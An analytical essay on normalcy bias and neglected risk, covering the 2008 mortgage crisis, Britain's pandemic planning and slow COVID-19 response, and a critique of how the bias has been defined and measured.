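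The differences were moderate. According to NBER's *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (2009), households at the 90th percentile of experience held a share of stocks 5.7 percentage points higher than those at the 10th percentile. Recent years counted for more, but early experiences faded very slowly. Malmendier, Pouzo and Vanasco (2020) point out that theories in which investors overweight only the last year or two cannot explain effects that last for decades.

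Generations differ in many ways besides the returns they have seen, so an experiment is a useful check. In *Does Experiencing a Crash Make All the Difference?* (2018), participants who went through a simulated crash held 6% less of their assets in stocks than those who did not.

Anyone can look up what shares did in 1931, so people who judge risk only from their own lifetimes are ignoring available evidence. That may be reasonable if they think the economy has changed since then. Either way, caution after a crash should fade as people who remember it retire.

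### The Lehman scenarios of 2005

Before 2008, analysts described the coming disaster in the US mortgage market. In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated how much a pool of subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) would lose under five scenarios for house prices. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012), a paper by three economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta, reproduces the figures.

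| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| (unnamed) | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

Weighted by these probabilities, the average loss is 6%, which investors could tolerate. Only the meltdown scenario threatened the top-rated securities made from such loans. In that scenario house prices fell by about 14% in total, but in 20 large metropolitan areas they actually fell by more than 30%. By 2012 analysts expected losses of about 22% on similar loans. Lehman's analysts had therefore understood fairly well how losses depended on house prices, but had given very little weight to a fall in prices. A writer at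 Econlib (2013), an economics website, was bewildered that experts could answer the hard question about losses correctly but misjudge the easier one about house prices.

Forecasting house prices may have been harder. Many analysts believed that prices had not fallen nationwide since the 1930s. If the learner's formula is extended to this case, someone who had seen 70 years without such a fall would put the chance of one in the next three years at about 4%. Lehman's analysts gave the meltdown a similar chance, 5%, so they were not complacent if judged on that record alone.

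They had other evidence, however, that house prices were no longer behaving as they had in the past. Paolo Pellegrini, who worked for the hedge fund manager John Paulson, looked at how fast prices had risen instead of how rarely they had fallen. After inflation, they rose by 1.4% a year from 1975 to 2000 and by more than 7% a year over the next five years. He and Paulson concluded that prices would have to fall a long way to return to their trend, and Paulson's firm made $15 billion by betting that they would. Lehman's base scenario, by contrast, assumed that prices would rise indefinitely from an already unusual level.

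Other analysts, who valued collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), never considered a national fall in prices. Many CDOs bundled the riskier slices of mortgage securities, and the analysts based their valuations on how often such slices had got into trouble together in the past. This had seldom happened, because the data came from years without a national fall. Mortgage analysts modelled individual borrowers, so they could work out what a fall would do even without an example of one. Investors eventually lost money on fewer than 10% of the top-rated mortgage securities issued in 2006, but on about 90% of the top-rated CDOs.

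The two groups of analysts sometimes worked for the same bank. At UBS, mortgage analysts warned in published reports that even a small drop in house prices would wipe out the risky slices, while the bank invested heavily in CDOs made from them. UBS had lost $38 billion by June 2008. Foote and colleagues do not know why the warnings had so little effect. They suggest that the people who saw the danger either had no reason to speak up or could not get others to listen.

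### "This time is different"

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, in *This Time Is Different* (2009), studied financial crises in 66 countries over as many as eight centuries. The title refers to the belief that crises happen to other people, in other countries and at other times, because we have learned from past mistakes. People who believe this may know a great deal about earlier crises but have a theory of why their own situation is different. In the 1970s the theory was that developing countries had strong commodity exports and skilled officials, and were investing the money they borrowed well. Before 2008 it was that the United States had unusually sophisticated markets and regulators.

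Knowing about past disasters did not protect the Medici bank either. Edward III of England had ruined three great Florentine banks in the fourteenth century by defaulting on his debts. The Medici, who knew the danger of lending to kings, banned such loans in the agreements that set up their branches. They then began to make exceptions and eventually lent heavily to Edward IV. His default was one of those that helped bring down the bank.

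Historians choose stories like these because they ended badly, which leaves out the booms when conditions really were different and no crisis followed. Robin Greenwood and co-workers (2022) avoided this problem by counting booms in 42 countries whether or not a crisis followed. When credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly for three years, the chance of a financial crisis in the next three was about 40%, compared with 7% in normal times. A banker in such a boom who expected no crisis within three years would have been right more often than not, even though the risk was nearly six times its normal level.

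*Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) presents a model of how neglected risks can cause a crisis. In the model, investors want safe income and ignore certain unlikely risks. Banks respond by creating securities that seem safe but are exposed to those same risks. Since nobody charges for the risk, banks issue too many of these securities, and when investors notice it, they all rush back to traditional safe assets. The banks do not need to deceive anyone, because they may neglect the same risks as their customers.

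*Neglected Risks*, a later paper by the three economists, explains why investors might notice risks so late. People judge the state of the economy by what seems typical of it, and a run of good news is typical of good times. One or two pieces of bad news do not change their judgment, but enough of them change it suddenly. An ordinary Bayesian learner would adjust a little each time. Foote and colleagues list the titles of reports by JPMorgan's housing analysts, which fit this description. In December 2006 the analysts saw "early stabilization signs" in falling house prices, and in September 2007 they thought prices were near the bottom. Their report that November began with "UGLY!". This is only one team at one bank, but the sudden change in its view is hard to explain as gradual learning.

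### Mistaken beliefs or bad incentives

Bankers may instead have seen the danger and ignored it because their pay rewarded each year's profits. Guttentag and Herring had already noted that a loan officer whose bonus depends on new lending has little reason to investigate risks that may take years to appear, by which time the officer may have changed jobs. A bank that expects the government to rescue it also has less to fear. Credit Slips' *Why Housing?* (2012) argues that incentives were central to the housing bubble, and that financial firms exploited what borrowers and investors could not see about mortgage securities.

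Bankers who knew what was coming should have protected their own money, so the losses at many of their firms suggest that they did not know. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, which both made subprime loans and turned them into securities, were among the three biggest losers. Executives at Bear Stearns had invested personally in two of its hedge funds that collapsed in 2007. But a firm's losses are not the same as its employees' losses, and some executives had already made enough money to afford being wrong. Lucian Bebchuk and co-workers (2010) calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top executives of Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and those of Lehman Brothers about $1 billion.

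In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014) separated bankers' beliefs from the influence of pay by looking at the bankers' own homes, since bankers earn no bonus for buying a holiday house at the top of the market. They chose 400 mid-level managers who worked on mortgage securities, mostly from the attendance list of an industry conference in early 2006. They then used public records to compare these managers' homes with those of 400 analysts who followed other kinds of companies and 400 lawyers outside property law.

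| In 2005, per 100 homeowners | Mortgage securities managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of a home without buying another | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Purchases of a second or more expensive home | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, the managers bought homes at a higher rate than both the analysts and the lawyers, but only the difference from the analysts was statistically significant. The managers bought more aggressively in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than in New York. From 2000 to 2010, they did worse from buying and selling homes than the analysts did. Managers who worked for sellers of mortgage securities did worse than those who worked for buyers, although one would most suspect the sellers of knowing the truth.

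The managers' incomes had risen sharply, which might explain some of the purchases. But people who expected their bonuses to disappear would have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes during the boom, and on average the managers did not. They sold many of these homes between 2007 and 2009. Half of the managers were 40 or younger in 2006, so they had never seen a national collapse in house prices.

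Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have bet against housing elsewhere. The study also gives little evidence of what the managers thought of the loans they handled. A manager could know that a pool of mortgages was bad and still expect house prices to rise. In later lawsuits, investigators found emails in which people who created these securities called them garbage. Pay can also shape beliefs, because people like to believe in a market that is making them rich.

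Shareholders provide a separate test because they do not collect bonuses for making loans. Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong (2017) studied bank shares in 20 countries from 1920 to 2012. If shareholders had recognised the risk in a credit boom, they would have demanded a higher return for bearing it. Instead, after the most extreme 5% of booms, bank shares returned about 37% less than safe assets over the next three years.

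The evidence is strong that most people in the mortgage business did not expect a crash, but weaker on whether they knew they were selling bad loans. Misplaced optimism and knowingly selling bad loans could both have contributed to the crisis. Studies cited by Cheng and colleagues found that lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they planned to sell the loans on. But Foote and colleagues point out that sellers openly labelled loans for which nobody had verified the borrower's income, and investors bought them anyway because they expected rising house prices to cover any default.

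Requiring lenders to keep part of each loan helps if they know which loans are bad, but it does little if they would willingly keep them all. Foote and colleagues therefore favour making the financial system able to withstand a large fall in house prices. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply to their paper, objects that regulators still deserve blame for letting households bet several times their net worth in a market that even professionals misjudged.

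### Warnings about share prices in 2025

Central banks have since become more willing to warn publicly about complacency. In September 2025 Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, called share prices "fairly highly valued". The Bank of England's financial policy committee wrote in October that the risk of "a sharp market correction" had increased. By one measure, US shares were about as expensive relative to profits as at the peak of the dot-com bubble in 2000. The committee was particularly concerned about technology companies focused on AI. In November the European Central Bank warned that investors' mood could change abruptly if those companies' earnings disappointed.

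Investors may have good reasons to expect high profits, so high prices do not prove that they are neglecting a risk. Warnings that prices are too high are also hard to act on. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, asked whether "irrational exuberance" had driven share prices too high. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, kept rising for more than three years before it crashed. Even at its lowest point in October 2002, it was slightly higher than on the day he spoke.

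## COVID-19: pandemic plans made before 2020 and the slow first response

Governments took the threat of a pandemic more seriously than Lehman's analysts took a housing crash, which they had described but thought unlikely. Britain ranked pandemic influenza as its highest civil risk, and in 2016 its health department put the chance at 3% a year, because there had been three pandemics in the twentieth century. That is a 26% chance over ten years, but only about 6% over the two years a minister might spend in a job.

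COVID-19 has killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and about 22 million by estimates of excess deaths. Heather Hallett, a former judge, chairs Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic. In *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) concludes that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

### Warnings and rehearsals

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel of politicians and health experts set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned in its report *A World at Risk* that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. But the first known cases of COVID-19 appeared about three months later, so governments' failure to act on the report is weak evidence of complacency.

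They had more time to act on their own exercises. One, Exercise Alice, was about Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that kills about a third of known patients.

| Exercise | Scenario | What it found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, England, February 2016 | MERS spreads from 3 patients to 50, with about 650 contacts | Hospitals would need trained staff, protective equipment and beds; 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing | The health department assigned the actions to nobody and completed only some |
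| Cygnus, UK, October 2016 | Seventh week of an influenza pandemic affecting up to half the population | Plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic | 14 of 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020 |
| Crimson Contagion, United States, January to August 2019 | Influenza from China makes 110 million Americans ill and kills 586,000 | Agencies disagreed about who was in charge; the country could not make enough protective equipment | Officials drafted a report in October 2019, but little changed before the virus arrived |

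Participants in Exercise Alice discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before. They asked for a briefing paper on it, but the department never produced one. The department also paused a study of quarantine in East Asia to reduce its workload.

After Cygnus, ministers asked for work on more radical ways to slow transmission. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board but left that work out of its plan. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while staff prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Hallett thinks the board would have missed its deadlines anyway. Two former ministers argued that these preparations had helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and built up stocks of medicines.

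Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that hearing about Cygnus and the board had reassured him that "essentially everything was in hand". An exercise can therefore make a minister feel safer even if nobody fixes the problems it exposed.

### Planning for the wrong disaster

British officials had planned for a pandemic deadlier than COVID-19 turned out to be, but they had planned for influenza. The national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 had one scenario for pandemic influenza, with 750,000 to 820,000 deaths, and one for any other new infectious disease, with at most 1,000. By June 2023, COVID-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK.

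The smaller of Britain's two scenarios was based on severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. People with SARS rarely infected others before they had symptoms, so health workers could stop it by finding and isolating patients and their contacts. Influenza spreads before symptoms appear and passes from one person to the next in about three days, which leaves little time for tracing. COVID-19 also spread before symptoms appeared, but it took about five days to pass from one person to the next, and nobody had a vaccine or a proven drug for it. Neither scenario covered a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza.

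The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those would die. For the 67 million people in the UK in 2020, this gives

**67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths**

The UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011 said it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus, and aimed to "cope with" up to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. It advised people who were well to carry on with their normal lives as far as possible, with basic precautions. Officials giving this advice in early 2020 would have been following the plan, though an observer might have suspected normalcy bias.

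Hancock told the inquiry that accepting the spread of the disease was a much bigger mistake than planning for influenza. He had an interest in blaming the strategy, which he had been responsible for since 2018 and had not changed. But New Zealand's experience supports him. New Zealand had also planned for influenza, but its plan included stages for keeping the disease out and stamping it out. The country closed its border and locked down in March 2020, and it had recorded only 25 COVID-19 deaths by the end of the year.

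SARS and MERS had shown that coronaviruses could be dangerous, so Hallett rejects some witnesses' claim that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. In 2018 the WHO had also added "Disease X", an unknown future infection, to its list of research priorities.

It is harder to say how much planning would have been reasonable. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies team, said it did not have the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic. Two of the inquiry's own expert witnesses thought it unreasonable to expect full preparation for an unknown disease on this scale. After a disaster, the missing plan looks obvious, and people tend to overlook the other missing plans that were never needed. Hallett proposes building systems that are useful against many diseases, such as testing and contact tracing that can expand quickly. This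 approach depends less on predicting the next disease correctly, but it needs funding even in years without a pandemic.

The 2009 swine flu, Britain's last pandemic before COVID-19, officially killed 457 people in the UK. Hallett writes that it lulled governments into a false sense of security. During Cygnus, participants relied on their memories of 2009 instead of consulting the plans. As in the Ahr valley, people judged the next event by a recent mild one.

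### The first weeks of 2020

British officials remained confident as the virus arrived. BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that Jenny Harries, then England's deputy chief medical officer, called the country an "international exemplar" of preparedness at an early press conference.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, covers the decisions of the UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments. According to the *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the first response lacked both information and urgency. With few tests available, ministers did not know how far the virus had spread, and the health department gave them misleading assurances. But Hallett writes in the full report that all four governments knew of a worst case in which up to 80% of people would catch the virus and a great many would die. She calls February 2020 "a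 lost month".

The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, reports that Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair a meeting of COBR, the government's crisis committee, until 2 March. Neither COBR nor the cabinet met during the school holiday in February. By 13 March it was clear that the country had several times as many cases as officials had thought. The government advised people to limit contact on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March.

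The inquiry cites an estimate from modelling that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. A week matters this much because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three and a half days, they quadruple in a week. The estimate is uncertain because nobody can know whether people would have complied as well when the danger was less visible. The inquiry also found that a lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the advice of 16 March had come sooner.

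Normalcy bias could explain some of the inaction in February. So could the 2011 strategy, which called for little action until large numbers of people fell ill. Ministers also lacked the means to contain the virus without a system for mass testing and tracing. In the United States, fear of causing panic may have contributed. President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in March 2020 that this was why he played the virus down.

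### The Global Health Security Index

Outside experts had also rated Britain and the United States highly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index in October 2019. They gave each of 195 countries a score out of 100, based on its ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, its health system, its international commitments and its political risks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. Britain ranked first in the rapid response category.

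The index's report emphasized that no country was fully prepared. The average score was only about 40 out of 100, and the United States scored just 25 for access to healthcare. But a high overall rank was easier to remember than these reservations. Hallett points out that the only answer to what Britain was prepared for would have been its 2011 strategy. The index measured a country's capacities and plans, but could not establish whether its leaders would use them or whether the plans were any good.

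Several early studies found that countries' scores on the Global Health Security Index did not predict how well they coped with COVID-19. Abbey et al. (2020), for example, found that the index did not predict responses among rich countries. Some studies even found that higher-scoring countries had more deaths. Worldwide comparisons are less reliable, because many poor countries have young populations and failed to record most of their COVID-19 deaths.

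Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both problems by using estimates of excess deaths and adjusting for age. They found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality. However, some of the researchers had worked on the index, and the result did not hold when they used estimates that relied more on reported deaths. The index may therefore distinguish strong health systems from weak ones, but that would not make it a good guide to which of the highest-scoring countries would do best.

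Trust may have mattered more than preparedness. In a study of 177 countries, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) found no clear link between preparedness scores and infections or deaths, but countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. Trust could make people more willing to follow advice, although a government that handles a pandemic well may also earn more trust.

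### South Korea and Taiwan

The 2015 MERS outbreak killed 38 people in South Korea and caused a political scandal. Afterwards the country changed its laws so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency and trace patients' movements through phone and bank card records. Hallett writes that it also developed spare hospital capacity and a network of public and private laboratories. In late January 2020 officials asked companies to develop tests for the new virus and approved the first on 4 February.

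The United States and South Korea confirmed their first cases at almost the same time, but the US government's test kit was faulty, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of February. Britain's public health agency had never planned for mass testing.

SARS killed 73 people in Taiwan in 2003. The government then set up a permanent command centre for epidemics and required hospitals to keep stocks of protective equipment. On 31 December 2019 health officers began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. Within weeks the government banned mask exports, started rationing masks and expanded production. By the end of 2020 Taiwan had recorded 7 COVID-19 deaths and South Korea about 900, compared with more than 70,000 in the UK.

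The two countries had other advantages. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so both could control who came in. Many people already wore masks when they were ill or the air was polluted. Taiwan's government had political reasons to distrust early reassurances from China.

Countries did not need experience of SARS or MERS to respond well to COVID-19, and having it did not guarantee a good response. New Zealand did about as well as Taiwan without having had a serious outbreak of either disease. Canada did much worse than Taiwan, with about 15,000 deaths by the end of 2020, although SARS had killed 44 people there and a public inquiry had recommended reforms.

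Experience with earlier epidemics probably helped South Korea and Taiwan because their governments acted on it with laws, stockpiles and laboratories. Britain had access to much the same lessons. After the country's only confirmed SARS case in 2003, an exercise called Shipshape drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine, border checks and protective equipment. The virologist Philip Mortimer warned that Britain needed more laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds. But nobody in the UK had died of SARS, so the epidemic was closer to a near miss for Britain.

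### What the public believed

Several surveys found that most of the public thought COVID-19 was more dangerous than it was, contrary to the idea that people generally underestimate unfamiliar dangers. In *COVID-19 Risk Perceptions in Japan*, Chiba, Nakata and colleagues (2024) asked 40,000 people to estimate their chance of catching the virus within a month and their chance of dying if they caught it.

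| Japan, February 2023 | Actual figure | People who said 5% or more | People who said less than 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching COVID-19 within a month | 0.20% | 50.2% | 17.7% |
| Dying if infected | 0.24% | 29.8% | 27.1% |

The actual figures count only confirmed cases. If there were ten times as many infections as confirmed cases, the monthly risk would be 2%, still well below what half the respondents thought. The risk of dying would fall below 0.24%. People also find very small percentages hard to judge, so some answers may be mostly guesses. More than a quarter of respondents greatly underestimated the risk of dying.

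This survey took place three years into the pandemic, when the danger was no longer new, but Chiba and colleagues cite American research from March 2020 that also found people greatly overestimated the share of cases that ended in death. Another American study they cite found that people overestimated the danger to the young and underestimated the danger to the old, and a single tendency to underestimate danger cannot explain both errors.

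Takemura, Sato and colleagues (2022) surveyed about 18,000 Japanese people aged 65 and over for *Characteristics associated with optimistic or pessimistic perception about the probability of contracting COVID-19*. Asked to recall April and May 2020, 8.8% said they had thought it not at all likely that they would catch the virus, 7.1% said they had thought it very likely, and most chose an answer in between. The optimists may have been right about their own chances, because Japan had recorded only about 115 cases per million people by 1 May. People with paid jobs were more likely to expect infection, possibly because they met more people.

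The government asked residents to stay at home that spring but could not legally compel them. The number of people going out in major cities fell by 60% to 80%, which is hard to reconcile with widespread complacency.

### The preparedness paradox

Successful preparation can make a danger look exaggerated, an effect called the preparedness paradox. If a government contains an outbreak early, few people die, and voters may conclude that the effort was unnecessary. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a threat is serious. If it is serious, the chance of avoiding visible harm is 90% with precautions and 10% without them. If it is not serious, no harm will occur either way.

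When precautions are in place and nothing happens, the chance that the threat was serious should fall only slightly:

**(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%**

Someone who forgets about the precautions will use 0.1 instead of 0.9 and get 9%. They mistakenly treat a quiet outcome as if nobody had done anything to bring it about.

People can also use the paradox to excuse waste, since anyone who spends money on an imaginary danger can claim credit when nothing happens. Before the year 2000, engineers fixed a great deal of software so that computers wouldn't misread the date, and few systems failed. Countries that had done much less also had few failures, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary. Comparisons like this are the best way to tell whether preparations worked or the danger was exaggerated.

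Swine flu made preparation look foolish, though it was not a true case of the paradox, because the virus really was mild. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine in 2009 and used only a small fraction of them, and critics mocked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot. Over the next decade the state let its stock of masks shrink from more than a billion to little over 100 million, and the country ran short of masks in 2020.

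The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board described a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards. Between 2009 and January 2020, for example, Britain committed only about £3.8 million to studies that researchers would keep ready for a pandemic. Hallett cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the government more than £376 billion, about 100,000 times as much.

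In 2026 the evidence of renewed neglect is mixed. The British government published its reply to the inquiry's second report in March. The public hearings ended that same month, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Resilience and preparedness (Module 1) Report* page. Hallett had recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and in autumn 2025 the government held a large one, Pegasus, which simulated an outbreak of an enterovirus rather than influenza.

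WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left rules on sharing virus samples and vaccines for later negotiation. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down about $500 million in projects on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind some of the first COVID-19 vaccines. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections. Many vaccine researchers disagreed and said the cuts would slow the response to the next pandemic. The United States, which had again ranked first in the security index in 2021, left the WHO in January 2026.

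## Whether normalcy bias is a real psychological tendency

*Normalcy Bias* (2026), an article on the website Resilience, treats normalcy bias as a hazard exposed by the second report of Britain's COVID-19 inquiry, published in November 2025. But the term is useful only if it refers to a cause of inaction rather than the inaction itself, and Britain's 2011 influenza strategy could also explain why officials did so little in February 2020.

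### Where the term came from

In a 1986 inventory of findings from disaster research, the American sociologist Thomas Drabek wrote that the initial response to a disaster warning is disbelief. This describes only a first reaction, which may pass quickly, as when someone disbelieves a fire alarm for ten seconds and then walks downstairs.

In 1994 Haim Omer and Nahman Alon gave normalcy bias its usual definition and paired it with an "abnormalcy bias", underestimating victims' ability to cope. Both were reserve officers in the Israeli army's mental health service and had worked with Gulf War victims. They wrote mainly about how to help people through a disaster, and argued that helpers should preserve as much as possible of victims' everyday roles, relationships and sense of their own past. They therefore did not regard attachment to normal life as simply a weakness.

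According to *Normalcy Bias*, an online guide to cognitive biases, officials who withhold some of what they know often make two errors at once. They think the threat is unlikely, and they think people could not use the information if disaster struck. Some of the Colombian politicians who objected to the hazard map for Armero may have reasoned this way. Popular accounts usually mention only the first error, so they blame the public more than officials.

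The idea has been especially influential in Japan. Yamori's *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias* (2009) describes it as central to disaster psychology. A Japanese review, *How to recognize cognitive biases in risk perception in case of disasters*, treats it as an established bias. The Japanese Red Cross Society's *Be aware of gap between recognition and action to improve disaster preparedness* (2016) uses it to explain why some people did not flee the 2011 tsunami and why hikers on Mount Ontake photographed the 2014 eruption instead of escaping.

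### The 70% and 80% claims

Writers often say that about 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. They usually rely on Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, which gives a figure of about 70%. The article doesn't identify the study behind this number, but it credits four publications at the end, including Time magazine.

*How to Get Out Alive* (2005), the Time article by Amanda Ripley, contains two possible sources of the 70% figure. It reports that at least 70% of World Trade Center survivors talked to others before leaving, which is a measure of milling. It also says that 10% to 15% of disaster victims stay calm and act efficiently, another 15% or less lose control, and the vast majority do very little. Subtracting the first two groups from 100% leaves about 70%.

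Ripley takes the description of the largest group, "stunned and bewildered", from the British psychologist John Leach. Vorst (2010), in *Evacuation Models and Disaster Psychology*, gives Leach's figures as 10% calm, 75% apathetic and 15% overactive. Undercurrent's *Survival Psychology of Divers* (2007) also gives 75% for the middle group. The 80% may come from a rounder version, the "theory of 10-80-10", in The Week's *They lived to tell the tale*, an extract from a book by Ben Sherwood.

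*Why people freeze in an emergency* (Leach, 2004), which Ripley cites, uses witness testimony, survivor debriefings and official reports on shipwrecks and aircraft emergencies. Witnesses often described people freezing. Their accounts are good evidence that freezing happens, but can't be used to estimate what percentage of people freeze, because the witnesses weren't a random sample and a passenger who sits still in a burning plane is easy to remember.

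Leach's groups and percentages probably derive from much older estimates by the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst, who published his account of disaster behaviour, *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster*, in 1951. According to *Military Psychiatry and Disasters*, by Jones, Harris and colleagues, Tyhurst thought that 12% to 25% of people behaved effectively, 60% to 75% were dazed, stunned and bewildered, and 10% to 25% were highly agitated. Leach's groups are very similar, even in their wording.

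All these estimates describe people in the middle of a sudden disaster, such as an explosion or an earthquake. They do not measure how many people dismiss a warning. Jones and colleagues give the example of a dazed survivor tidying one corner of a destroyed room. Tidying is a normal activity, which may be how the figure became linked to normalcy bias, but the survivor surely knows that something has happened.

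Dynes and Quarantelli (1973), in *The Family and Community Context of Individual Reactions to Disaster*, cite a study that found a much lower figure even for the dazed state. At most 14% of respondents in a random sample of a disaster area had shown early signs of it. They also describe a tornado after which victims and people nearby, with almost no official help, got at least two-thirds of the 927 casualties to hospital within about four hours. The share of people who are dazed must vary between disasters, and people may not remember or admit being dazed, but 14% is the only one of these figures that comes from a random sample.

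Vorst estimates that about 20% of people refuse to evacuate when a threat first appears. This is closer to what normalcy bias means, but Vorst gives no data for the estimate, and people refuse for many reasons besides disbelief.

### Freezing and disbelief

Some people do stop functioning in an emergency. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Johnson, who worked on safety for the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, asked people to perform unfamiliar but basic tasks under pressure. Ripley reports that about 45% of them stopped moving or speaking for 30 seconds or more.

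In *Survival psychology*, Leach (2011) attributes this kind of paralysis to a failure of thinking under threat. Leach and a colleague tested parachutists' working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds) shortly before a jump, after landing and on a day without a jump. Novices and experienced parachutists were equally impaired before the jump. Leach thinks such impairment may help explain why some parachutists whose main parachute fails die without opening their reserve.

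A falling parachutist who freezes is unlikely to think that all is well, so freezing is a different problem from discounting a warning. A more convincing warning might persuade someone who doubts the danger, but someone who freezes needs to have practised the response. Before the 1977 runway collision in Tenerife, a passenger named Paul Heck studied the plane's safety diagram and pointed out the nearest exit to his wife. When the plane caught fire, she could not speak or move until he ordered her to get off.

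### What a measurement would need

To show that normalcy bias exists, researchers need a measure of it other than the inaction it should explain. Otherwise the argument is circular: residents ignored the siren because they had normalcy bias, and the proof that they had it is that they ignored the siren. The researchers also need to measure it before the disaster and use it to predict who will stay. Then they have to rule out other explanations:

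- **Optimism bias**, the belief that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to others. A survey could ask people about their own house and their neighbours' houses. Someone with normalcy bias should underestimate the danger to the whole street.
- **Missing information.** Researchers could give everyone the same complete warning and see whether people with calmer histories still respond less.
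- **Reasonable doubt.** A low estimate is an error only if it is lower than the evidence justifies, so someone has to compare it with how often similar warnings come true.

Normalcy bias might also result from a more general way of thinking. *Psychology and Disaster* (2016) argues that people quickly turn contradictory information into one coherent story, keep it until enough evidence accumulates against it, and then switch suddenly. The sudden change in JPMorgan analysts' housing reports fits this account. If this account is right, people should be as slow to give up an alarming story as a reassuring one.

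### Attempts to measure it

Toyama and Nagamine (2022), in *Is There a Normality Bias in the Spread of COVID-19?*, surveyed 710 adults in Tokyo online and concluded that the bias can occur even in a long event such as a pandemic. An important strength of the study is that it related people's beliefs to their behaviour two months later. But the beliefs that predicted unrestrained behaviour concerned ways of preventing infection and self-restraint, which differ from a belief that life is normal. People who felt safe may also have been right about their own risk.

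Miyamura and Tanaka (2016), in *Analysis of Change of Disaster Prevention Awareness in Hidaka City, Hokkaido*, compared a 2014 evacuation survey with one from the same area just after the 2011 earthquake. They concluded that normalcy bias kept residents from preparing, and that having people they felt close to reduced the bias. Both conclusions depend on inferring the bias from questionnaire answers. Residents could have become less active because preparing is tedious, and someone with a close friend or relative nearby has more help and more reason to prepare, whatever they think of the danger.

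Kiymis and Kaya (2025), in *Development of the Disaster Risk Perception Scale*, created a questionnaire on how people perceive disaster risk and examined its connection with preparedness. Someone who lives in a safe place could score low by judging their risk accurately, so a low score isn't necessarily evidence of normalcy bias.

The best evidence for something like normalcy bias comes from near-miss experiments and from surveys that linked people's financial caution to the stock returns they had lived through, though neither was designed to measure it. Both compare people who could have had the same information but had different experiences. However, they support narrower claims about lucky escapes and investment returns. Surveys in which most people overestimated their risk from COVID-19 are evidence against a general tendency to underestimate unfamiliar dangers.

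The definition of normalcy bias is also wrong in some cases about which kind of experience makes people complacent. Dynes and Quarantelli describe a strong tendency to play down danger in communities with a tradition of dealing with disasters. Like the Mississippi residents who remembered Camille, people in these communities may be confident because they have been through disasters, not because life has been normal.

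### Did the bias exist before the disaster?

Yamori accepts that the concept of normalcy bias has helped researchers notice overly optimistic decisions. But he argues that the bias is not strong while people face an alert and mostly develops afterwards, as they try to make sense of the emergency.

Cases in which people ignored a warning and came to no harm can test whether normalcy bias is a real tendency. In Japan in February 2010, most people told to evacuate for a tsunami stayed where they were, as did many residents near the Nevado del Ruiz volcano in 2023. If either event had ended badly, it would probably be a standard example of normalcy bias. The outcome could not have changed what residents were thinking beforehand, so a label that depends on the outcome describes their thinking poorly.

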